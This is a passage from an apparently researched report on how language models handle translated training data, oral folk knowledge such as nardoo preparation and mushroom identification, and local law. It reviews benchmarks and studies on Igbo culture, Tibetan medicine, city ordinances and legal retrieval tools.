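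Vanmassenhove presents this as a position for debate. Researchers with a more practical outlook might see the flattening as useful standardisation. Nobody yet knows how much machine-written text will change the way people speak. In a language with several dialects, speakers may also disagree about how much standardisation they want.

### Training on translations deliberately

Developers who deliberately train on translated text provide the cleanest evidence of what it does to a model. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages into Arabic, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili and Welsh. They used a fairly small translation model and gave it one sentence at a time. The resulting dataset, TransWebEdu, contains 1.7 trillion tokens, including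 the English originals. They then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it from scratch.

On tests of reasoning and understanding in Swahili and Welsh, this model beat every other model Wang and colleagues tried, including one with twice as many parameters. It scored below every comparison model on French grammar and vocabulary, and it also did badly on questions about everyday life in Indonesia. The researchers then continued training it on a mixture of about half translated text and half ordinary web text. The web text came to about 45 billion tokens, less than 3% of all the text the model had been trained on.

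| Test (% correct) | Translated text only | After adding web text | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, average of several tests | 44.4 | 44.4 | 40.6 |
| Welsh, average of several tests | 38.7 | 40.1 | 37.1 |
| French grammar | 67.2 | 73.1 | 79.8 |
| French vocabulary | 63.0 | 76.5 | 79.0 |
| Indonesian culture, standard language | 49.6 | 59.8 | 66.4 |
| Indonesian culture, Jakarta dialect | 48.1 | 55.5 | 58.9 |

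The model trained only on translations did no better than guessing on the Indonesian questions, which Indonesian speakers wrote from scratch with two possible answers each. Training it on a fairly small amount of web text then helped a lot, though less in dialect than in the standard language.

The table has no grammar or local culture results for Swahili and Welsh, which matter most here, because Wang and colleagues tested grammar only in French and local culture only in Indonesian. A Swahili score that doesn't change after training on authentic Swahili text may mean that the model had little left to learn, or that the tests don't measure what it learned. The comparison models also differ in size and training data. Wang and colleagues did not train a matching model on authentic text alone, so their results show that translated text can produce a competitive model, but not how that model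 compares with one trained on the same amount of authentic text.

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) came closer to that comparison in *MultiSynt/MT*. They translated another 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 languages, mostly European, for a total of about 4.8 trillion tokens. They then trained models of the same design, with about 2 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Some were trained on the translations and others on HPLT 2.0, a collection of existing web pages in those languages.

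The models trained on translations scored about 15% higher than those trained on native pages, averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish. They needed about 28 billion tokens to match what the others achieved with 100 billion. However, the English pages used for translation had passed a strict quality filter, while the native pages came from a different collection with its own filtering. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that the better source material could explain the entire gain. They also point out that a small language might have very little text left if developers filtered it as strictly, so translated text may still be the practical choice.

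### What average scores miss

Translated tests favour models trained on web pages translated from English, because those pages contain many of the subjects and assumptions behind the questions. Idahl and colleagues compared the test questions with translated and native web pages and found that most tests were closer in content to the translated pages.

The Norwegian experiments show how much the choice of test can matter. In both of the country's official written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk, models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster. On Norwegian versions of two American tests of common sense and science, models trained on translations did better by the later stages. A developer who used only the American tests would have concluded that translated text was better for Norwegian.

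Multiple-choice tests also reveal little about how well a model writes. Idahl and colleagues trained models on text from three translation systems of different quality. In Swedish, the only language where they could compare all three, the models had nearly identical test scores. But when they used DeepSeek V3.1 to compare passages the models had written in five languages, it rated the models trained on better translations as more fluent.

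The judge rated the translation-trained models as no less fluent than models trained on native text. In blind comparisons, however, human raters preferred the native-trained models more often in Swedish, Finnish, Dutch, Danish and Spanish, and the translation-trained ones more often in Bokmål. These results are preliminary, with 243 judgements for Swedish but only 20 for Spanish. If they hold up, speakers notice something in the translation-trained models' writing that the judge's ratings don't capture.

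These languages all have far more text than Fijian or Greenlandic. Idahl and colleagues did not test the smallest languages in their collection, where translation makes the largest difference to the amount of text. They recommend using translations alongside native writing. The French and Indonesian results support this, but nobody has yet worked out the best proportions for a language with only a few million words of native text.

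### Which side the machine writes

Developers of translation systems have long used back-translation, a method that keeps machine-translated text out of the language the system is learning to produce. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch showed its value for neural translation systems in 2016. To build an English-to-Fijian system, a developer takes Fijian sentences that people wrote and has an existing program translate them into English. The new system then trains to produce the original Fijian from the machine's English.

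Any grammatical mistakes the old program makes end up in the English half, where they make training less efficient, but the new system still learns to write Fijian from Fijian speakers. If the developer had translated English sentences into Fijian instead, the new system would have learned to imitate the old program's Fijian, including its mistakes.

Mistakes in meaning are harder to contain. If the old program confuses two plants when it translates into English, the new system will learn to use the wrong Fijian name for each, in otherwise correct sentences. The method also assumes that people wrote the Fijian sentences. If a third of them are undetected machine translations, the system will learn to copy those too.

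The same idea can work for language models. Idahl and colleagues mention FineTranslations, a dataset that translates text from more than 500 languages into English. A model trained on it can learn some of what Fijian writers know without anyone adding machine-written Fijian to the web. But this does little to improve the model's Fijian, so it helps people who ask about Fiji in English more than people who ask in Fijian.

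### How much of the loop researchers have shown

Some evidence supports each step of the loop. Volunteers published unchecked machine translations in Greenlandic, and a widely used training collection contained a lot of machine-translated Yiddish. The experiments on French, Indonesian and Norwegian show that models trained on translations can produce less natural text and contain less knowledge about local life. But none of the studies traces an error from a published translation into a new model and back onto the web.

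Greenlandic comes closest to showing the loop, because bad text from early translation programs preceded bad text from newer ones. But Greenlandic also builds very long words out of many parts and has little digital text, so a system could translate it badly even if it had never seen a faulty Wikipedia article. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what the newer systems trained on. They could then look in the newer systems' output for particular mistakes from the early programs that a system is unlikely to make independently.

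The experiments on deliberate training also cover only one round, in which a model learns from translations of good English, a fresh and fairly reliable source. In the full loop, each model's translations would help train the next translation system. The earlier experiments on repeated training suggest that errors can build up this way, but they mostly used large languages.

Large translated collections make the question more pressing. Idahl and colleagues warn that future translation systems may train on their data if crawlers collect it from the web. For Maltese, their collection has 182 times as many tokens as HPLT 3.0, the largest comparable collection of native web text. If a developer merged the two without giving the native pages extra weight, authentic Maltese would make up about 0.5% of the merged text. In the earlier example of a growing bias, the error reached 20 times what each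 new model added even when 5% of the text was authentic. Idahl and colleagues have marked their data as synthetic, so a careful developer can avoid the problem as long as the label stays with the text when others copy it.

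## Folk knowledge that is spoken, local or restricted

Machine translation can only translate what somebody has written, and much of what people know about plants, weather, farming, healing and ritual exists only in speech and practice. When this knowledge reaches a language model, it usually does so in four steps: someone who knows a practice tells or shows it to an outsider, the outsider writes part of it down, a summary leaves out the place and the conditions, and a model blends the summary with better-known traditions. Some gaps in the record are deliberate, because communities may restrict who can learn a practice.

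### How nardoo lost its instructions

Nardoo is an Australian fern whose spore cases people can grind into flour. The spore cases contain thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1, so eating too much nardoo can cause beriberi, a deficiency disease. The Yandruwandha people of Cooper Creek, in central Australia, ate nardoo safely. According to *Burke and Wills and Nardoo*, by the Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens, the Yandruwandha processed nardoo in a way that partly neutralised the enzyme, and their varied diet supplied the vitamins they needed.

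Folk knowledge can lose details when it is passed on. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills ran short of food at Cooper Creek and lived mainly on nardoo after the Yandruwandha moved on. They knew it was food but did not fully understand how to prepare it, and both died, probably of beriberi. *The Aboriginal Story of Burke and Wills* (2024) argues that the explorers had cut themselves off from local knowledge by taking no Aboriginal members on the last part of the journey. According to State Library Victoria's *Burke, Wills & Aboriginal guides*, their companion John King went looking for the Yandruwandha and lived with them for months until a rescue party came. His survival doesn't show which part of the Yandruwandha's cooking or diet kept him alive.

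The written record doesn't settle that either. A medical review, *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, reports that the explorers made the flour in the European way and speculates that they may not have soaked the fern long enough.

Public summaries leave out more detail. The Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia* describes how people in north-west Victoria roasted nardoo's spore cases, discarded them, ground the spores and made cakes. It warns that nardoo needs correct preparation, but mentions neither soaking nor the enzyme. The Dig Tree's *Bush Tucker* instead says that people must eat nardoo with protein. Both could accurately describe local practice, since north-west Victoria is hundreds of kilometres from Cooper Creek and the methods may have differed. A reader who combines them could end up with a recipe that nobody used.

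A model would be trained on these summaries alongside far more text about ordinary cooking. Heat destroys most thiaminases, but the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures. If a model used general cooking advice to fill in what the summaries leave out, it would recommend cooking the flour thoroughly, which is sensible for most foods but could be dangerous for this one. This error is hypothetical, but researchers have looked for the same kind of blending in Tibetan medicine.

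### Three meanings of "correct"

An answer about a folk practice can be right or wrong about three things: whether the practice works, whether the community holds the belief, and whether the people who hold it said or did what the answer reports.

Some people in China believe that silver or garlic changes colour on contact with a poisonous mushroom. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张 and 胡, 2026), a report for Chinese state television, quotes a mushroom researcher who rejects both tests as unscientific. A model would be right to describe the silver test as a common belief, but it could kill someone by recommending the test.

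| Question | Silver test for mushrooms | Nardoo as food | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work? | No | Yes, with the right preparation and diet | Toxicologists and nutritionists |
| Do people hold it? | Some do | The Yandruwandha ate it in 1861 | Members of the community |
| Is the account faithful? | Only if it presents the test as a belief | Only if it keeps the place and conditions | Someone who knows the original practice or record |

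Sometimes nobody knows whether a folk remedy works. In *Holes in the web*, an October 2025 Aeon essay, the Cornell researcher Dennison describes how his father put off surgery for a tongue tumour that showed signs of malignancy. He instead took a herbal remedy from a practitioner of Siddha, a South Indian medical tradition, and the tumour disappeared after several months. Dennison still doubts that the remedy was responsible, and one recovery can't settle it. A model could describe the treatment faithfully and leave its effectiveness open, but it is unclear how to grade that answer on a test with a single mark for "accuracy".

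Test designers therefore need to state which question a test scores. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Based Large Language Model* compared answers about 26 herbs and supplements in cancer care with monographs written by experts. An assistant that looked up curated records answered correctly in 24 of 26 cases, against 16 for the best of nine general models from April 2025. This is good evidence that curated records help a model report medical findings, but the comparison did not test whether a model answers correctly about who uses a herb, or how.

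General tests of factual knowledge rarely include questions about folk knowledge. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of benchmarks, gave knowledge from oral tradition and community memory a score near zero. It also found a cluster of questions about Colombian municipalities in SimpleQA, which it attributes to individual question writers' interests. It recommends that evaluators ask who wrote the questions, what assumptions lie behind "correct", and whether the communities concerned have reviewed the test.

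### Tests built with knowledge holders

For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about proverbs, kinship, food, funerals and other parts of Igbo life in Nigeria. One asks for the lesson of the proverb that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach. Igbo linguists and other native speakers checked every question, and the researchers changed or removed any that the speakers disagreed on. Eight models answered each question by choosing from four options. For 59 of the questions, the models also wrote explanations of the answer, and a single native-speaking linguist graded 1,415 of the 1,416 explanations.

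On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other six models explained more than 4.5% correctly.

The multiple-choice scores are probably too high. One proverb means that people share resources first by extended family and then by nuclear family. One of the wrong options was equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", which a test-taker could rule out without knowing any Igbo proverbs. The explanation scores may be too low, because they depend on one linguist's standards. Uzor and colleagues plan to add a second rater. The linguist also gave every answer the same score for accuracy as for richness of detail. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be rich, but the linguist may not have judged the two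 separately. Newer models may also do better.

Six of the eight models showed no significant difference in cultural accuracy between English and Igbo questions, so better translation alone would not have helped them much. Of the other two, Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse in Igbo, while Gemini's score rose from 0.24 out of 2 with everything in English to 0.78 with everything in Igbo. Gemini may have learned things from Igbo text that it doesn't use when asked in English.

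Tibetan medicine has foundational texts, so researchers can check more precisely whether a model has replaced one tradition with another. *TreeProbe* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,719 questions based on the *Four Tantras*, the tradition's central work. Eight native Tibetan speakers with degrees in Tibetan medicine extracted the knowledge. Three Tibetan medicine physicians, one Chinese medicine physician and one biomedical physician then reviewed each question, and at least four of the five had to agree. When tested without a worked example, the best of six models, Qwen3.5, averaged 60.6% on the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would give 25%.

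Each question had three wrong answers: one that misused Tibetan concepts, one from Chinese medicine and one from biomedicine. Models chose the two outside answers more often than the Tibetan one, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that models drift towards outside traditions. This is weak evidence of drift, because random errors would also favour the outside answers by two to one. The reported scores are logarithms of this ratio. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, random errors would score about 0.69. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.91, or about 2.5 to one, while the lowest scores, around 0.5, were below the random level.

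A second experiment is more convincing. Zhang and colleagues took questions that a model had already answered correctly and offered it three valid treatments for the same disease, one from each tradition, while still making clear that the question was about Tibetan medicine. Four models kept the Tibetan answer in 72% to 85% of cases, but DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in only 50%. When the researchers replaced the Chinese treatment with one that was wrong even in Chinese medicine, DeepSeek chose it 40.5% of the time and the Tibetan answer 24.0%. Some of the earlier correct answers must have been lucky guesses, but guessing alone would not explain why DeepSeek chose the wrong Chinese treatment more often than the correct Tibetan one.

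Like the Igbo test, this one measures knowledge of a tradition, so a perfect score would not show that the treatments work. The results also come from a written tradition with licensed physicians. For an oral remedy known to one community, a model has less to learn from and fewer people can notice a substitution.

### Foraging guides and mushroom photographs

An unfaithful account of wild food can poison someone. In 2023, 404 Media's *‘Life or Death:’ AI-Generated Mushroom Foraging Books Are All Over Amazon* reported on machine-written books for beginners. Leon Frey, a foraging guide quoted by Fortune (2023), found that some suspect books listed smell and taste as identifying features, which could encourage readers to taste an unknown mushroom. A detection program rated samples from such books as 100% machine-written, though such programs can be wrong. The problem continued, and the OECD's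 *AI-Generated Books Spread Misinformation on Amazon After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) records the removal of books with false mushroom advice after media coverage. It describes injury or death as plausible, not as having occurred.

Foragers can now send a model a photograph instead of consulting a book. 张 and 胡 report that three members of a family in Guizhou, China, fell ill in July 2026 after eating wild mushrooms that an AI tool had identified as non-toxic. *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning* (Yang, 2026) reports that French poisoning specialists said in November they suspected AI identification of contributing to a jump in cases. A good mushroom season could also have raised the numbers. South Korean agencies warned against using AI to identify wild mushrooms but reported no poisonings caused by it. Only 17% of the country's native mushrooms are confirmed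 as edible, according to the OECD's *South Korean Authorities Warn Against Using AI for Wild Mushroom Identification* (2026).

A photograph can leave out the same kind of detail as a written summary. The deadly amanita resembles a white termite mushroom, a popular food in China. The amanita has a ring on its stem and a cup at its base, while the termite mushroom has no ring and has a long, root-like base that runs down to a termite nest. A photograph taken from above may show none of these features. Another poisonous species looks like an oyster mushroom but glows at night, which a daytime photograph can't show. An experienced forager would dig up the base or ask where the mushroom grew. A model could prompt the user for the same details, but the user would have to know how to check them.

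### When people stop asking

Even an accurate model could damage folk knowledge if people stopped consulting anyone else. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates this with 25 people over 100 rounds. It represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, people can pay for a traditional sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample from near the middle, or not learn at all. The AI samples only within 0.75 standard deviations of the centre, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve.

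Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve from the 100 most recent samples. People earn more when their sample brings this estimate closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek out neglected knowledge, and they adjust their choices after seeing what each method earned. But every ten rounds a new generation treats existing public knowledge as everything there is to know, so the range it samples from can shrink. Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

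| Discount on AI answers | Distance after nine generations | Multiple of the no-discount distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 4.4 |

The paper gives the two multiples as 2.3 and 3.2. Rounding could explain the first difference, but the second doesn't fit the paper's own distances.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Without new generations, the tails get thinner but the damage doesn't keep growing. The effect is minimal if the AI's limit is two standard deviations, which leaves out only about 5% of the curve. The effect also shrinks when people learn faster which method is more worthwhile. Peterson describes the curve as a metaphor, so the numbers are not a forecast for any real body of knowledge.

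The simulation may be too optimistic about oral knowledge, because people in it can still pay to learn rare knowledge once they realise it has become valuable. Dennison's Aeon essay describes an architect who wanted to learn to make a traditional limestone-based brick, but the last artisan who knew the method had died.

In a later economic model, *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu et al., 2026) assumes that a person who works out an answer also adds a little to what the community knows. If AI advice replaces that effort, shared knowledge can decline. For example, a farmer who asks a chatbot when to plant no longer discusses it with the neighbours. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the outcome depends on how much people reduce their effort, which Acemoglu et al. did not measure. It also questions the assumption that AI cannot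 create general knowledge. Both papers favour better ways to pool what people know.

### More varied answers, but whose?

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how varied models' claims are. They gave 27 models 200 prompts on each of 155 topics and split the responses into 70 million claims. After grouping claims with the same meaning, they expressed diversity as an equivalent number of equally common claims. A model that made four claims equally often would score 4. If it made one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, it would score about 1.2.

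Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family except Qwen, which counts against the idea that models inevitably become narrower. But GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, while the top 40 Google results averaged at least 3,110. Models were considerably more diverse when given web pages to draw on. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, possibly because they memorise more.

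The gains were uneven. Wright and colleagues compared the models' English answers about eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The answers reflected the English version significantly more for five countries, and did not favour the local version for any. Web pages helped most on topics where the search results were already varied. The searches ran from the United States, which may have put some countries at a disadvantage.

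None of this directly contradicts Peterson, because Wright and colleagues studied what models produce, while Peterson simulated what people choose to consult. Wright and colleagues also used only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which excludes most of the knowledge discussed here. Their measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a model that produced a hundred false Secoya remedies would score as more diverse than a model that gave one real remedy.

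A system can also leave out local knowledge on purpose. Dennison spoke to a leader of a chatbot project that advises more than 8 million farmers in Asia and Africa. The chatbot relies mostly on government and development databases. Because the research literature doesn't document many local practices, the chatbot omits them, even though they might work. Published research gives the organisation a defence if the advice fails, so a more diverse model would not change this policy.

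### Models as recorders

Models could also help save knowledge that would otherwise disappear. With a community's permission, they could transcribe and translate interviews and make old records searchable. The herb assistant shows how much a curated collection can improve a model's answers. *IKTRACE* (2026) shows that software can help find material by searching academic papers for Indigenous knowledge that communities may not know researchers have published. Reviewers accepted 94.87% of its labels for communities and cultural references. Three researchers who work closely with Indigenous communities also judged 82 of the search results they reviewed, or 78%, useful to the communities. The communities themselves have yet to lead reviews, and they may disagree with these judgments.

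Interpreting the material is harder. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that seven models did poorly at labelling features of rituals, such as their purpose and length, in 567 texts about 73 cultures. A developer who used models like these to turn field notes into a database could introduce errors into the only record of a ritual.

The Indian non-profit SEVA built the largest collection in Dennison's essay by travelling from village to village. Since 1992, it has documented more than 8,600 local practices in farming, animal care and conservation. Funders question whether the practices are scientifically valid, while some research institutions suggest that SEVA should pay for the validation itself. But a practice can be recorded accurately even if nobody has tested it. If each entry states who described the practice, where and under what conditions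 they use it, and whether anyone has tested it, a model can describe the practice without claiming that it works.

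## Local law and the accuracy of models by place

Local law is easier to check than folk knowledge because it is usually written down, and a city office or court can confirm the current rule. But the text can be hard to find, and a model may instead give an outdated rule or one from a larger jurisdiction.

### Public but scattered

The United States has no central list of where its cities and counties publish their laws. Many codes appear on commercial websites suited to reading one page at a time. Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues (2026), in *Freeing the Law with LOCUS*, collected 9,239 local codes, mostly by writing download software for each publisher's site. Much of the difficulty lay in finding and downloading the codes, which meant dealing with blocks on automated visitors and with towns that share a name. A small model then turned about 7 million pages into text for roughly $0.30 per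 thousand pages, or about $2,100 in all.

Even a complete collection would not be enough to determine which rule applies, because state, county and city rules can all cover the same rental, and which one prevails may depend on the subject. Peskoff and colleagues left that problem for later work. Their public version has one code for each of 2,309 counties, either the county's own or its largest city's, whichever is longer. For Alameda County, that means the county's code or Oakland's, so Berkeley's would not be included.

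The researchers plan to share the other 7,000 or so codes only with people who sign an agreement. They worry that developers would otherwise train on the texts and spoil them for future tests. This protects the tests, but models may learn less about smaller places as a result.

Foreign legal rules can help or mislead a model answering questions about local law. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026) saw both effects in *TW-LegalBench* when they translated exam questions on Taiwanese law into English for GPT-4o. The model's accuracy rose on a law about public servants' assets, which draws heavily on American legislation, and fell on tax and other subjects that depend on Taiwan's own figures. Chen and colleagues also cite a test on Chinese criminal law in which models kept applying old rules after legislators had amended them.

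### The same problem in three cities

Curran and colleagues compared the accuracy of models on the law in Los Angeles, London and Sydney by asking about the same practical problems in each city, because the statutes differ. They took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit, split evenly between housing, employment, family matters, and crime and traffic, and removed anything that gave away the location. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro which law applied in each city. Two lawyers checked whether each model's summary matched the provision it cited. Citing a slightly wrong subsection counted as a minor error.

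| City | Any error | Major error | Any error, housing only | Any error, leaving out "no law applies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 55% | 50% |
| London | 55% | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 79% | 68% |

The last column is recalculated from the published counts. About a quarter of Gemini's answers were that no written law applied. All of these answers count as error-free in the main rates, although some may have been wrong.

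Only 0.5% of the answers cited a law that doesn't exist. Far more often, they cited a real law but got the section or its contents wrong. A tenant who looked up the law would find it and might not read far enough to notice the mistake.

The sharpest contrast was within Sydney. All 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy act contained at least a minor error, compared with 39% of the 33 that cited the Fair Work Act, an employment law that covers all of Australia. Curran and colleagues suggest that people write more online about the laws of larger jurisdictions, which gives models more to learn from. California has 39 million people, compared with 8 million in New South Wales.

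They did not test this explanation, and they had no access to the models' training data. A simple version of it doesn't fit London, because England and Wales have about 60 million people and the models still did worse on London than on Los Angeles. The way a place organises its law may also matter. The Los Angeles answers cited 37 different laws, and more than half of the citations were to four California codes, while the London answers cited 78. Three cities are too few to separate these explanations.

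Curran and colleagues also found that inconsistent answers may be a warning sign of error. They asked each model every question ten times, counted how often the most common answer appeared word for word, and graded only that answer. Answers repeated more often were less likely to be wrong. The correlation between the number of repeats and the error rate was −0.89, where −1 would mean that the error rate fell with every additional repeat.

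The researchers had set the models to choose the most probable word each time, so the answers should hardly have varied. They probably varied because tiny differences in computation can change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses. A model that has learned a provision well has fewer of these near-ties. The correlation was weaker for GPT-4o, at −0.60, and could have been due to chance. It also describes averages over groups of answers, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular answer is right.

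### Recognising a rule and recalling it

Those three models are now two years old. Most of the 15 models in the Colombian study that Manrique and colleagues published in October 2026 are newer. Without web access, they answered the 305 multiple-choice questions, 682 questions that called for a short written answer and 55 that called for a full analysis of a case. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best multiple-choice score, 0.905, but no model averaged more than 0.451 on the written answers.

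These two scores use different scales. Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. The score for written answers mostly measures how far the facts in an answer overlap with those in an expert's reference answer. Suppose the reference contains two facts, and a model gives both plus four true facts that the expert left out. The answer includes every reference fact, but only a third of its facts are in the reference, so the factual part of the score is 0.5 even though nothing in the answer is wrong. A score of 0.45 therefore doesn't mean that 55% of the answers were wrong. A legal expert, with two students checking the citations, graded a sample of the answers and judged about 42% of them useful to a practising lawyer, which was much more generous than the automatic grading.

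Some of the gap is real, however. A model has to recall a written answer from memory, but it only has to recognise the right answer to a multiple-choice question, where random guessing would score 0.25. Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for one exact fact, such as the judge who wrote a ruling. Another asked which article sets out the requirements for becoming a conciliator. The answer is Article 28 of Law 2220 of 2022, and the models averaged 0.09.

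The models scored higher when explaining the difference between two legal concepts (0.51) than when saying whether a particular rule exists (0.28). A model can't work out specifics such as an article number from general principles.

The same weakness appeared in the citations. On 350 of the questions, the models cited legal sources 5,140 times. Only 53.2% of the citations were correct, while 45.2% referred to a real source that didn't support the claim and 1.6% referred to a source that didn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was also the grader, though people who checked a sample found it harsher on its own answers than on those of other models.

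A reader without legal training would struggle to tell the good answers from the bad. Every model scored high, between 0.73 and 0.82, on an automatic measure of whether an answer addressed the question. Across more than 11,000 answers, this measure had a correlation of only 0.08 with correctness.

Producing the questions and reference answers took a lot of work from very few experts. Students and the project's legal team proposed 1,084 questions, and a legal assistant screened each one. One of three specialist evaluators then corrected, returned or rejected the question, and the specialist and the assistant made the final decision together. Administrative law and procedural law each had two specialists and the other eight areas had one each, so a specialist handled four areas on average. The team discarded 42 questions and edited 93% of those it kept.

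This is a sensible way to make the most of scarce expertise, but no second expert answered the questions independently, so nobody knows how often the answer key is wrong. In areas with only one evaluator, a specialist's mistake could easily have gone uncorrected.

The results from Taiwan follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered 81% of 16,493 multiple-choice exam questions correctly. But when given the facts of criminal cases and asked which provisions applied, every model got less than 10% of its citations right.

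A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on Taiwanese text, was the best at citing. It got 9.9% of its citations right, compared with 1.1% for a general Llama model about 50 times its size. The small model answered only 45% of the exam questions correctly, so it had probably memorised citations from court judgments without understanding the law much better. Even memorised local text is useful for a system that has to cite the right article.

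Every model missed the same 290 exam questions. They involved 149 statutes, including the law that set up the National Palace Museum. That is about two questions per statute, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by adding a few important laws to the training data.

### Looking up the law

If models are bad at reproducing exact provisions, a developer can supply the text. In retrieval, the developer collects official documents, divides them into passages and labels each one with its place and date. When a tenant asks about deposit interest in San Francisco, a search program finds the passages that best match the question and adds them to the model's prompt. The model writes an answer from those passages and cites them. A more careful system also checks each claim against the cited passage, then gives the answer, requests a missing fact or refers the tenant to someone else.

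Each step can go wrong. The collection may contain the city's ordinance but not the notice with this year's rate. San Francisco's and Berkeley's rules use similar words, so a search that ignores the place label may return the wrong city's rule. The model can misread the right passage. If four steps each work 95% of the time and fail independently, all four work only about 81% of the time.

Companies sold retrieval to lawyers as a way to prevent false answers before anyone had published evidence that it worked. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, in *Hallucination-Free?* The tools gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time.

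In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested newer tools from the same two companies, which promise that the tools can survey the law of all 50 states. The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, scored 83%. Before a model reads a passage, STARA adds definitions, cross-references and the surrounding sections to it.

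The errors show where retrieval breaks down:

| What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing text | STARA searched only statutes, but Utah, Oregon and Nevada set some of the rules in regulations or policy documents |
| Outdated text | STARA presented a Michigan benefit formula as current, although it applies only to benefit years that began before October 2000 |
| Wrong place | STARA twice cited another state's law |
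| Misread provision | Westlaw AI concluded that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, citing provisions that don't allow it |

Asking about fewer places at once seemed to help. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all 50, it changed 12 of 24 answers and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

The answer key was incomplete. It came from a survey that takes government attorneys more than six months to compile. When the researchers read the statutes behind 181 "yes" answers that had been scored as wrong, they found that STARA was right in 135 cases and the attorneys had missed the provision. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%.

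That figure somewhat overstates STARA's accuracy, because the researchers rechecked only the cases where STARA and the attorneys disagreed, and both could be wrong in some cases where they agreed. The researchers also didn't correct the commercial tools' scores in the same way. Doing so probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives on three sample questions turned out to be right.

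A test from November 2026 covered housing law in Sydney, the subject on which the late-2024 models had done worst. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, official texts on renting in New South Wales and added safeguards one at a time. Two legal experts graded its answers to 300 questions. Serious failures included misstating the law, giving an unsupported deadline and answering when the model should first have asked for a missing fact.

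| System | Correct outcome | Serious failures | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text only | 82.3% | 20.7% | 58.7% |
| Plus a check of place, type of tenancy and topic | 83.0% | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| Plus an answer built from selected evidence | 83.7% | 11.7% | 72.0% |
| Plus a check of each claim against its source | 83.7% | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| Plus the option to ask, abstain or refer | 84.0% | 5.7% | 82.3% |

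The safeguards cut serious failures from about 62 answers to 17, but a developer who measured only correct outcomes would have concluded that they did almost nothing. Even with the safeguards, one tenant in 18 would still get a seriously flawed answer.

These results are encouraging for a small model, but the collection contained only tenancy law from New South Wales, so the system never had to pick the right state from several with similar rules. It also used texts from a fixed date, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle a change in the law. Neither this study nor the one by Afane and colleagues tests how a current general-purpose model with live web search, which many tenants would probably use, performs on city ordinances.

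### Questions that name no place

Retrieval by place works only if the system has the user's location, which people may leave out because they don't realise it matters. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant whose landlord won't repair the heating. A bad answer is that the tenant generally has 30 days to file a claim, which presents one possible deadline as a universal rule. Refusing to discuss housing law wouldn't help either. A good answer is that the deadline depends on the place, the lease, the date of notice and where the tenant files the claim.

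A model may also assume a large jurisdiction by default. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Pro began its answer to an employment question with "Assuming you're in California". This is only one reply, and stating the assumption at least lets a user in Nevada object. Other models may cover several places at once. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026), a study of Hong Kong's rules, found that answers could get longer when the prompt named no jurisdiction, probably for this reason.

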